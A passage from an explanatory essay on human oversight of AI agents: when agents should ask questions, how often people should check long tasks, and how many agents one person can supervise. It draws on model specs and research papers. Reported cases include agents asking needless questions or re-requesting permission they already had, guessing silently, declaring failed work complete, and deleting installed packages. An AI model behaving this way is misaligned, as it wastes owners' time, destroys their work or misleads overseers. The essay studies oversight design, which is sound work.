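An answer is most useful before the agent starts the work that depends on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent is misreading the dates, copying takes four hours, and a final review would catch the mistake, forcing the agent to start again. An answer at the start saves 48 minutes on average. After two hours, it saves 24 minutes, because half the copying may already need redoing. Fifteen minutes before the end, it saves three minutes, which is no more than the question takes.

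Other answers are just as useful later. The agent can find out at 5:00 or at 8:30 who should receive the email announcing the new database, as long as it does so before sending the email. Waiting may even be better, since the agent might find the list of recipients in the meantime.

The agent can't ask everything at the start, though, because it discovers many problems only by doing the work. It can't know about the duplicates until it opens the old database. A good time to ask the first questions is therefore after it has looked through the material and before it has changed much.

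### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. These include guidance on when to involve a person, but neither company gives its models a formula for deciding.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, adds that in agent work the model should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects (changes its actions cause beyond the task). OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

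Much of the new guidance concerns the scope within which an agent may act alone. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report, describes several of the examples. In one, the model proposes limits before booking a business trip to London, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another, a user has let the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices of less than $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, because this is a common sign of fraud.

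A permission can stop applying before anyone withdraws it. In the invoice example, the user who gave permission was thinking of ordinary invoices. Suppose a familiar invoice for $4,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance of being fraudulent, and one with new bank details has a one-in-ten chance. The expected loss from paying rises from 40 cents to $400, so a three-minute question is well worth asking.

Other examples are about when not to ask. Clubic describes a user who has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, the model checks once and then orders it. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a model helping someone compare job offers. Without asking first, it can assume they still want the predictable hours they once mentioned,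 as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October revision also moved the control of side effects from root level, where only OpenAI could set the rules, to user level, where users can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, although he mentions an AI model's opinion that it makes little difference in practice. An owner who is tired of questions might well now tell the agent not to worry about side effects.

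Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* addresses the same question with fewer rules. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a person, such as keeping its choices reversible so that it can continue. It also wants Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, and says that pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. Both recommendations follow from the expected-loss rule, because a mistake does less harm when a choice is reversible and more when an action is destructive.

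OpenAI and Anthropic both want the model to proceed through ordinary uncertainty and stop only for consequential steps. They differ more in how the model should recognise such a step. OpenAI relies more on limits the user agrees to in advance, whereas Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, except where errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical.

For the migration, an agreed scope might allow the agent to read both databases and write to the new one, but forbid it to send email or delete anything. Even an overconfident agent can follow these limits, because it doesn't have to notice that it might be wrong. But nobody can list every problem beforehand. An owner setting limits at 5 p.m. wouldn't have mentioned duplicate addresses, so the agent would need judgement to handle them under either document.

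Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Model Spec examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The case of the changed bank details fits his description, because almost any accountant would check them. The case of the 600 addresses is harder, because a reasonable assistant might ask, search the invoices, or keep both addresses and mention it later.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Finding out how models actually behave requires giving them tasks with missing information and observing what they do.

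### Removing information on purpose

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did this with long tasks from three existing tests of AI agents. They all work for Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI. They chose tasks that agents could complete, or at least get well into, with full instructions, so that a later failure would probably come from the missing information.

A language model read each set of instructions and marked the removable pieces. It sorted them into four kinds: the goal (what to produce), constraints (such as a date range), inputs (which file or database to use) and context (such as who "the team" is). It also gave each piece rough ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how badly the task would suffer without it and how easily an agent could guess it. To decide which pieces mattered most, the researchers multiplied the damage by one minus the guessability, which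 is the expected-loss formula with ratings in place of minutes and probabilities.

They then deleted one or two pieces and had agents attempt the shortened task several times. If every attempt failed, they called the missing information outcome-critical. They called the task divergent if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and benign if agents reliably worked out what was missing. They also removed cases where the deletion had created a different but complete task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "Find all users", which an agent can complete correctly as written. The final set has 285 tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

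Finally, the agents got a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model played the user and had the original instructions. It answered questions about the deleted pieces, and for any other question it told the agent to use its best judgement.

The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a test in which agents use a variety of online services and other software tools. Each figure is the percentage of 100 tasks that a model completed in at least one of three attempts. The last column follows from the number of attempts with a question and the average number of questions in them:

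| Model | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, but could ask | Questions in 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 207 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 484 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 139 |

The drop in the middle column partly reflects how the tasks were chosen, since half were included because agents always failed them without the deleted information. The recovery from asking is more informative. Asking recovered 21 to 32 percentage points, but no model matched its performance with full instructions, even though it could ask without penalty and the answers were immediate and correct.

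How much asking helped depended heavily on what was missing. Asking raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 37% to 78% when a constraint was missing, and from 41% to 84% when an input was missing. When context was missing, the model completed 92% of the tasks without asking and did no better when it asked. Few tasks were missing context, but they show why an agent shouldn't ask about every gap.

In the other two tests, the models differed more in whether they asked at all. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software, GPT-5.2 asked often, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked, so the tool could not help it. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm, every model improved, but only by four to seven points. The test's 85 variants come from just 13 original tasks, and differences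 this small could be chance.

### Needless questions and silent guesses

Another language model read the attempts that included a question and labelled what went wrong. It judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of those attempts, compared with 15% for Opus 4.5 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate of the opposite fault, too little clarification, ranged from 21% for GPT-5.2 to 31% for Gemini 3 Flash. A model can commit both faults in one job, for example by asking unnecessarily about the file format and then guessing the date range.

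These labels must undercount silent guessing, because they cover only attempts in which the agent asked something. Sonnet 4.5 asked nothing in 133 of its 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas. It was right not to ask in some of them, since a fifth of the tasks were benign. But half of the tasks were outcome-critical, and an agent that doesn't ask on those will nearly always return a wrong result.

The wording of the instructions seems to affect whether an agent notices a gap. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently assumed the wrong thing. When the detail was deleted entirely, they sometimes realised that something was missing. Larger gaps may also be easier to notice. With one piece of information missing, Opus 4.5 completed 61% of the MCP-Atlas tasks without asking questions and 74% with questions. With two pieces missing, it completed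 39% without questions and 81% with them. People are vague far more often than they leave an obvious gap in a sentence, so agents may miss more gaps in ordinary requests than in most of this test.

An agent that asks also has to handle the answer correctly. GPT-5.2 misread the reply in 30% of the attempts in which it asked, and Opus 4.5 in 13%, according to the labelling model. The most common fault was putting several questions into one message, though it is debatable whether this is a fault. A compound question may be harder to answer well, but each interruption takes up the owner's time, so three questions in one message are usually better than three messages.

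At most 4% of any model's attempts were labelled as having a timing fault. But the researchers didn't vary when the answers arrived, so this result can't show how quickly an answer loses its value.

All five models have successors, which may ask better questions. The simulated user is also more helpful than any owner, since it always knows the answer and never takes 80 minutes to reply. Real gaps may also be harder, because the researchers removed facts that someone had once written down, whereas the database's owner had never thought about how the dates worked and so never wrote it down.

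### How much the extra questions bought

How often an agent asks can depend heavily on what its instructions say about the person it works for. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and measured the average score on MCP-Atlas, which gives credit for partly finished work:

| What the instructions said about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
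| No way to ask | 0 | 39.3% |
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |
| Nothing | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Waiting beside the agent; do not guess | 266 | 64.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 showed some judgment about when to ask. It asked about once per attempt when the missing information was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and about once in five attempts when the information was benign and the user was busy. But it held back too much when told the user was busy. The instruction allowed any question that would prevent a factual failure, yet the model scored almost seven points lower than when it was told nothing about the user.

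The first 186 questions added 23.3 points, or about 12.5 per 100 questions, and the next 80 added 2.3. Pu and his co-authors leave the burden of answering questions for later work, but it can be estimated in time. Assuming three minutes each, the first 186 questions take an average of just under two minutes per attempt. They are worth asking if getting a whole task wrong would lose more than about eight minutes. The other 80 are worth asking only if it would lose more than 35. If each question instead takes up 15 minutes, because the answer is slow to arrive and someone needs the result, those thresholds rise to 40 minutes and almost three hours.

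GPT-5.2's many questions seem more useful than the label "unnecessary" suggests. On the same measure, asking them is better than never asking if a failed task wastes more than about 21 minutes, as it would in many long jobs. But Sonnet 4.5 made a slightly larger gain with fewer than half as many questions, so a large share of GPT-5.2's questions probably added nothing.

All of these figures overstate the benefit of asking questions, because in four-fifths of the tasks, agents failed or gave varying results without the missing information. If only one in ten real requests has such a gap, an agent that asks just as readily will ask far more needless questions for each useful one.

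### Fewer questions, or cheaper ones

The best reason to ask less is alert fatigue. The formula leaves it out because it counts three minutes for each question, however many came before. An owner who has answered nine questions about file names may answer the tenth, about the duplicates, without reading it.

Delay is a weaker reason not to ask when the agent has other work to do. It can copy the other customers' data while it waits for an answer about the 600. Asking still interrupts the owner, but the migration loses little time.

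However, the risk from small guesses adds up. An agent that makes ten independent guesses, each 95% likely to be right, has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong. If each mistake takes ten minutes to fix, each guess has an expected loss of half a minute, and an agent following the rule would proceed all ten times. Together the guesses have an expected loss of five minutes, which would justify one four-minute message covering all ten. The expected loss is higher if later work builds on the early guesses, because one mistake then spoils correct work too.

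People also can't be relied on to fill the gaps unprompted. The owner is so used to the company writing dates with the day first that they would never think to mention it. Advice to write clearer instructions helps only with omissions people notice. An agent that has opened both databases is better placed to notice that "03/04" could mean March 4 or April 3.

For reversible work, the job-offer example in the Model Spec suggests an approach that takes less time than asking or guessing silently. The agent keeps the newer address, saves the older one, and notes this in a line of the report for the 5:20 check. The owner can read the line in about ten seconds. If the guess has a 20% chance of being wrong and a mistake takes five minutes to fix at that point, this approach takes just over a minute on average, compared with three minutes for asking and six for a silent guess discovered at the end.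 It fails if the owner doesn't read the line, and it doesn't help with an email that has already been sent.

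## How often should checks be scheduled in a long task?

An agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, such as misreading a date. A scheduled check may be the only chance to catch such a mistake before the final review.

Current agents rarely notice errors of this kind in their own work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop 73 software features in two to ten stages. Each stage extended the agent's own earlier code and was checked by hidden tests, whose results the agent didn't see. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 22.6% of stages right after a failure, compared with 70.2% after a success. The gap was nearly as large (29.0% against 72.6%) when the researchers compared results on the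 same stage of the same task, so harder tasks don't explain it, although weaker agents may explain some of it.

Agents are more likely to miss errors that look normal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated 91.3% of explicit tool errors as a problem, but only 58.8% of wrong values that looked plausible. Their closing reports often leave out failures too. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents reported the work as complete and mentioned no shortcoming in 52% of the steps they had failed. Better agents may give even less warning. *CURA* (2026) compares how two agents that operate a computer through its screen performed on the same 361 tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although it failed the other 71.

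Automatic tests catch some of what agents miss. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), coding agents' reasoning overlooked the error in 76% of cases, yet the agents solved 72% of the tasks because a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem. But a test that only checks whether a date is valid won't flag 3 April entered as 4 March, so somebody has to compare the record with what the customer signed.

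### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

For *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, people usually checked whether the result was right, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, corrected the agent, and had it redo the work from there. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end.

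The researchers turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimise the expected time. It assumes that each step has a known probability of success and that one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time for the rest of the task is then

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ q(m) × [D(m) + F + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

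C is the time the check takes. P is the probability that every step since i is right. In that case the task continues from j, and V(j) is the shortest expected time from there. The sum covers the cases where a step is wrong, and q(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m, for each m from i + 1 to j. The person then spends D(m) inspecting steps i + 1 to m and F explaining the correction. The agent spends R(m) redoing steps m to j, and the task continues from step m − 1, the last one that was right. Zhou and colleagues leave F out when they place the checks, because every error needs correcting no matter when someone finds it.

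Their example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. A check, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The calculation works backwards from the end. Once the person has confirmed step 4, only the final check remains. It takes one unit, and there is a 15% chance of an error, which takes two more units to inspect and redo and then needs another check. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53. From step 3, the expected time is 2.96 with a check after step 4 and 2.39 without one, so it is better to wait until the end. Carrying on back to the start gives these times for the whole task:

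| First check after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 7.69 | 7.51 | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |

The first check should therefore come after step 2, when there is only a 49% chance that the agent has made no mistake, and the next should come at the end. The paper describes a slightly different result, in which a person who has confirmed step 2 checks again after step 3 and then after step 5. Under the printed formula, the expected time from step 2 onwards is 3.67 with that extra check and 3.22 without it, so either the example or the formula probably contains a mistake. Both schedules include a check after the two least reliable steps.

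### A square-root rule

Placing checks exactly requires a success probability for every step, which nobody has for a new job. A simplification gives a rough interval instead. Suppose every step has the same small error probability p, each check costs c, and inspecting a step and redoing it each take t. The person checks every k steps. If the first error is at position m in a block, inspecting takes m × t and redoing takes (k − m + 1) × t, so the total is (k + 1) × t wherever the error is. The chance of an error in a block is about k × p, which makes the cost per step roughly

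c/k + p(k + 1)t

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is lowest at about

k = √(c / (p × t))

With 60 seconds per check and 10 seconds per step, this gives an interval of 17 steps if the agent makes an error in 2% of steps, and 55 steps if it makes one in 0.2%. An agent that is ten times as reliable has an interval only about three times as long, because errors are rarer but each one spoils a longer block of work.

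| Seconds per step if the person checks every | 5 steps | 10 steps | 17 steps | 30 steps | 55 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 2% of steps | 13.2 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Errors in 0.2% of steps | 12.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. At a 2% error rate, checking every 10 or every 30 steps adds only about 15% more overhead than checking every 17. When Zhou and colleagues simulated checks at random steps, tasks checked at the best random frequency took only slightly longer than tasks checked on their model's schedule. For tasks with similar steps, then, a roughly correct number of checks gets most of the benefit.

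Computer engineers have used a rule of this kind since 1974, when Young worked out how often a long computation should save its state in case of a crash. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a version in which the best interval is √(2 × average time between failures × time to save). *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that, at this interval, the time spent on saving equals the time lost to failures.

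*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a square-root rule for agents and tests it on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations on large numbers. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and the harness discarded any block of steps that contained an error. When the researchers counted a check as one step's worth of computing, the best interval they tested was four steps. When they counted it as 16 steps' worth, the best interval was all 16 steps. The rule had predicted both results. The test was favourable to the rule because the steps were uniform and a program found every error.

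### Checking midway against checking at the end

Zhou and colleagues tested their own model for scheduling checks with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game, in 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks at the times set using the model and once with a check only at the end. The researchers kept the agent's speed constant and planted the same error in both versions.

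The midway checks reduced the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time, since people had fewer steps to consider. Midway checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

Midway checks would probably save less time in ordinary use. All the paired runs contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed (87.5% to 93% per step), about a third of runs would contain none, and a midway check would only add time to those. People also sat through the agent's own work, which took up 78% of the total time. Someone who does other work while the agent runs, such as writing a proposal, loses much less time when the agent has to redo something.

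Of the participants, 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, but this is weak evidence because they also had no other work to interrupt. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses posts by users of the OpenClaw agent, for whom checks before or after a run caused no trouble but requests during it did. However, one of the complaints was about an agent that kept asking for permission it already had, which is a different problem from a planned check. Nobody in the 48-person test tried evenly spaced checks, so the results support checking midway more strongly than this particular way of choosing when to check.

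### Adding the cost of coming back

The 60 seconds in the example cover only looking at the agent's work. Context recovery and getting back into the proposal can add several minutes, and these costs belong in c:

| Cost of each check | Interval at 2% errors | Interval at 0.2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 steps | 55 steps |
| 1 minute plus 3 minutes of recovery | 35 steps | 110 steps |
| 1 minute plus 9 minutes of recovery | 55 steps | 173 steps |

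If a check takes four times as much effort, the interval between checks should double. A good handover report makes each check easier, which justifies checking more often.

The calculation should include only the time that each return adds regardless of how many actions there are to review, though. If reading about each action takes five seconds, reading about 200 actions takes 1,000 seconds whether the owner does it in two sessions or ten, so reading time doesn't affect the best interval. If returning took no time beyond the reading, the owner might as well check every step. Time spent redoing work counts only if the owner has to wait for it. If the owner does something else while the agent redoes work, and only the inspection takes up the owner's time, the 17-step interval becomes about 24.

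Some work has to be reread from the start at every check, such as a report whose argument builds up over ten pages. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, show that with a fixed number of checks and a review cost that rises as the work grows, the gaps between checks should never get shorter. If the review cost is negligible, the gaps should be about equal. They tested this with AI models in the roles of worker, reviewer and judge. For ten web pages, each built in ten stages with three reviews, the average scores out of ten were:

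| Reviews after stages | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 5, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.21 | 7.74 | 7.56 | 6.58 | 4.36 |

Bunching the checks at the start or end of the task was worse than spreading them out, but ten pages are too few to show whether widening gaps work better than nearly equal ones. In a second experiment, with 40 literature reviews, every schedule with three checks scored between 4.86 and 5.06, so timing hardly affected quality.

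### Errors that a check doesn't find

The model and the rule both assume that a person who checks will recognise any error. This is optimistic, because people often approve dangerous actions they are shown. If each check finds an existing error with probability q, the same reasoning gives an interval of √(c × q / (p × t)). The 17-step interval then shrinks to 12 steps at q = 50%, and to six or seven at q = 14%. The formula therefore gives more frequent checks to people who are worse at checking, even though frequent checks that find nothing may well make them worse still. I would improve the checks before adding more of them.

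A better check needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's reading of the task. In *FeatureArc*, 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, only slightly more than the 50.4% of all stages that passed them. An agent that misreads the dates will write a test that expects the wrong dates. At 5:20 the owner would learn more by comparing ten dates with signed contracts than by reading that all tests had passed.

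The person may also have to check before anything has visibly failed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on 2025 models. Half had made their decisive error by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12 and showed outward signs of failure only by about step 16. A check at step 10 would have come in time for many of these runs, but only if the person examined the agent's decisions rather than waiting for an error message.

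The log often already contains evidence of the problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A report that lists unexplained contradictions first would give the owner a better chance of catching the error than a list of completed steps.

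In the same runs, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. An agent with a constant error rate of just under 4% per step would produce the same figure over 100 steps, because the first error in a failed run tends to come early even when every step is equally risky. The figure therefore doesn't show that early steps are riskier, and equally spaced checks already allow for the pattern. An extra early check makes sense when there is a specific reason to worry about the start, such as an unfamiliar date format that affects every record.

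### Better agents and irreversible steps

Zhou and colleagues based their success rates partly on trial runs of agents that have since improved. The stronger agent in *CURA* solved 80% of its tasks in about 19 steps each. If each failure came from a single independent error, about 1.1% of steps would have gone wrong, and the rule (with the same 60 and 10 seconds) would give an interval of 23 steps. That is longer than the average task, so one check at the end would be enough. In Zhou and colleagues' own simulation, a 16-step task also has only a final check when each step succeeds 99% of the time.

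Larger units of work still fail often. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in *FeatureArc*, passed only 79.2% of later stages even when all the earlier ones had succeeded. If a stage takes 30 minutes to inspect or redo and a check takes ten, the rule gives an interval of just over one stage. With agents like this, it makes sense to check finished stages rather than individual clicks and commands.

The rule fails completely when redoing the work can't repair the damage. In one run described in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, an agent deleted the software packages installed in its environment. Even when an earlier state can be restored, doing so may not be enough. Wang, Wen and their co-authors judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, mostly because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan again. *When Agents Act Unwatched*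 (2026) recommends concentrating people's attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and Zhou and colleagues suggest extending their model to include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

The rule can set the routine checks for the migration. Its 200 actions take four hours, or 72 seconds each, and a one-in-three chance of an error somewhere in the job means about a 0.2% chance per action. If returning to the job takes five minutes each time, and inspecting an action takes as long as redoing it, the interval is about 46 actions, or 55 minutes. Checks would then fall at roughly 5:55, 6:50, 7:45 and 8:40. The risk of misread dates is a good reason to move the first check up to 5:20, and the last should be at 8:45, immediately before the deletion. With an agent ten times as reliable, the interval would grow to about 144 actions and most of the routine checks could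 be dropped, but the owner should still check before the deletion.

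## How can one person attend to several agents?

A five-minute check every 55 minutes leaves the owner of the customer database with most of the evening free, so the owner may want to start more agents. Suppose the owner adds one that reminds customers about unpaid invoices and another that looks for renewal dates in old contracts. The three agents stop at different moments, but the owner can deal with only one at a time. An agent may have to wait because the owner is busy with another or hasn't noticed that it has stopped.

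### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have worked on this problem since the early 2000s. Fan-out is the number of agents or robots that one person can keep usefully at work. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again:

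fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 4, fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. While one agent works, the person has just enough time to deal with the other five.

If each visit also needs three minutes of context recovery, interaction time rises to 7 minutes and fan-out falls to 20/7 + 1, or about 4. Olsen and Goodrich thought that context recovery was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. They also expected it to take more effort as people added robots, because people have more to remember about each one.

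Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, likewise expect the number to rise when people can leave robots alone for longer or deal with them faster. But a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it covers no more ground. Similarly, an agent held up by slow tests can be left alone for longer but gets no more done. Detailed instructions can lengthen both the neglect time and the time a person spends on the agent. If they let the agent work alone for 40 minutes but raise the person's time to 8 minutes, fan-out is still 6.

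The formula assumes that agents stop one after another at convenient intervals. In practice, two may stop within a minute of each other and then none for a quarter of an hour. The next table keeps the averages of 20 minutes alone and 7 minutes per visit, but lets both times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution):

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before each visit (minutes) | Agents working at any moment |
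|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 81% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 90% | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 96% | 17.0 | 2.7 |

The third agent adds about half an agent's worth of work, and the sixth adds very little. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a person reaches 70% with slightly more than three agents.

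The owner also has a proposal to write. With three agents, a third of the owner's time is free, but it comes in stretches of about seven minutes on average, and the owner has to find their place in the proposal again at the start of each one. So someone with demanding work of their own should probably run fewer agents than the formula allows.

### Agents that wait unnoticed

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula. A drone that needs help may wait while its operator works out what to do, while the operator deals with another drone, or because the operator hasn't realised that anything is wrong. To measure these waits, they had 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew themselves, and the participants changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened, 7 times in one half-hour session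 and 13 times in the other.

Waits that the operator hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone and 82 seconds while the operator worked on the problem. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell added the waits to interaction time, the predicted fan-out in the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the display gave. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

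One version of the display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. This backfired, as people became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The researchers also counted a wait as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, which would have included time the operator spent thinking without touching the mouse. And the revised formula treats an agent's wait as if it used up the person's time. If each of three agents works for 20 minutes, waits unnoticed for five and then gets seven minutes of its owner's attention, the formula gives a fan-out of 2.7. The wait reduces the share of time each agent spends working from 74% to 63%, but it doesn't make the owner any busier. Cummings and Mitchell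 present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

People can also return too early. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. The paper's own model predicts a larger shortfall as the operator's estimate gets further from the truth. If each visit takes seven minutes and the owner looks in every 10 minutes on agents that could work for 20, fan-out drops from 3.9 to 2.4.

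Developers who run several coding agents also describe agents waiting unnoticed. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 people at a research organisation who showed how they worked, 8 of whom usually ran three agents at once. They started a second or third agent mainly to fill the time spent waiting for the first. To see which agent needed them, they glanced between windows and watched for a moving icon to stop, and they sometimes found an agent waiting on an unanswered question. People most often missed questions and errors, which needed the fastest response, and one developer described these delays as "wasting my agent's time".

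### When one of several agents should ask

Agents can also reduce the competition for a person's attention by finding some answers themselves. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that each lack one fact. An agent can search existing records for the fact, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. In each fixed-length period, an agent can make one search or do one unit of other work, and the person, if available, can answer one question. The best plan has the lowest expected total penalty, counting every period of delay, search, notification and answer.

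Their simplest case is a single agent with nothing else to do. In their example, a period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The person is available in half of the periods. There is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore succeeds 30% of the time. Every failure makes it less likely that the fact is there at all, so the chance falls to 21% on the second search and 4% on the fifth. When the agent should ask depends on what it costs to notify the person:

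| Cost of notifying the person | When to ask |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 | At once |
| 1.6 to 3.1 | After 1 failed search |
| 3.1 to 6.0 | After 2 |
| 6.0 to 11.7 | After 3 |
| 11.7 to 23.0 | After 4 |

At a cost of 1.5 units the agent asks at once, and at 8 it makes three searches first. If one unit is worth five minutes, the agent should ask at once whenever the notification takes less than eight minutes of the owner's time. I estimated earlier that a whole question takes two to five minutes, so with these values the agent would hardly ever search first.

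The agent can keep searching while its question waits. Finding the fact then saves the person an answer (1) and the agent an average wait of two periods (2), for a total of 3. The fifth search has a 4.3% chance of success, so it is worth 0.13, just enough to justify it. The sixth is worth only 0.07, which is too little, so the agent should stop after five failures.

It might seem that an agent with other work to do can afford to search before it bothers anyone. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fact is in the records, one search settles whether it is, and a notification costs 1. Their formulas then give these expected costs:

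| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Searching for an answer takes time that the agent could spend on its other work, but if it asks the person, it can keep working while it waits. The migration agent should therefore ask about the duplicate addresses early. An agent that can't do anything else until it has the answer has more reason to search first.

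In this example, though, asking first lowers the total cost by only about 1%, and it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. If the costs leave out some of the burden of a question, such as alert fatigue, searching first may still be better. The general pattern doesn't depend on this example. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of other work led the best plan to use more human answers in at least 88% of the cases Wang and colleagues tried.

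Asking first is also the better choice here only because the agent can withdraw its question. If it had to stop searching once it asked, it should search first, at a cost of 3.60. With withdrawal, it asks at once, searches if the person isn't available, and cancels the question if it finds the fact. In the paper's cases with repeated searches, withdrawal always lowered the cost, by an average of 1.9% to 6.6% depending on the setting. In 19% to 40% of those cases, it also increased the number of questions people answered, because agents asked sooner.

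The model includes a penalty for the notification even if the agent later withdraws the question, but none for the withdrawal itself. In practice, the owner may already be looking through old invoices when the question disappears. An agent should therefore be able to see that someone has opened its question, and tell them what it found instead of silently removing the request.

### Which question to answer first

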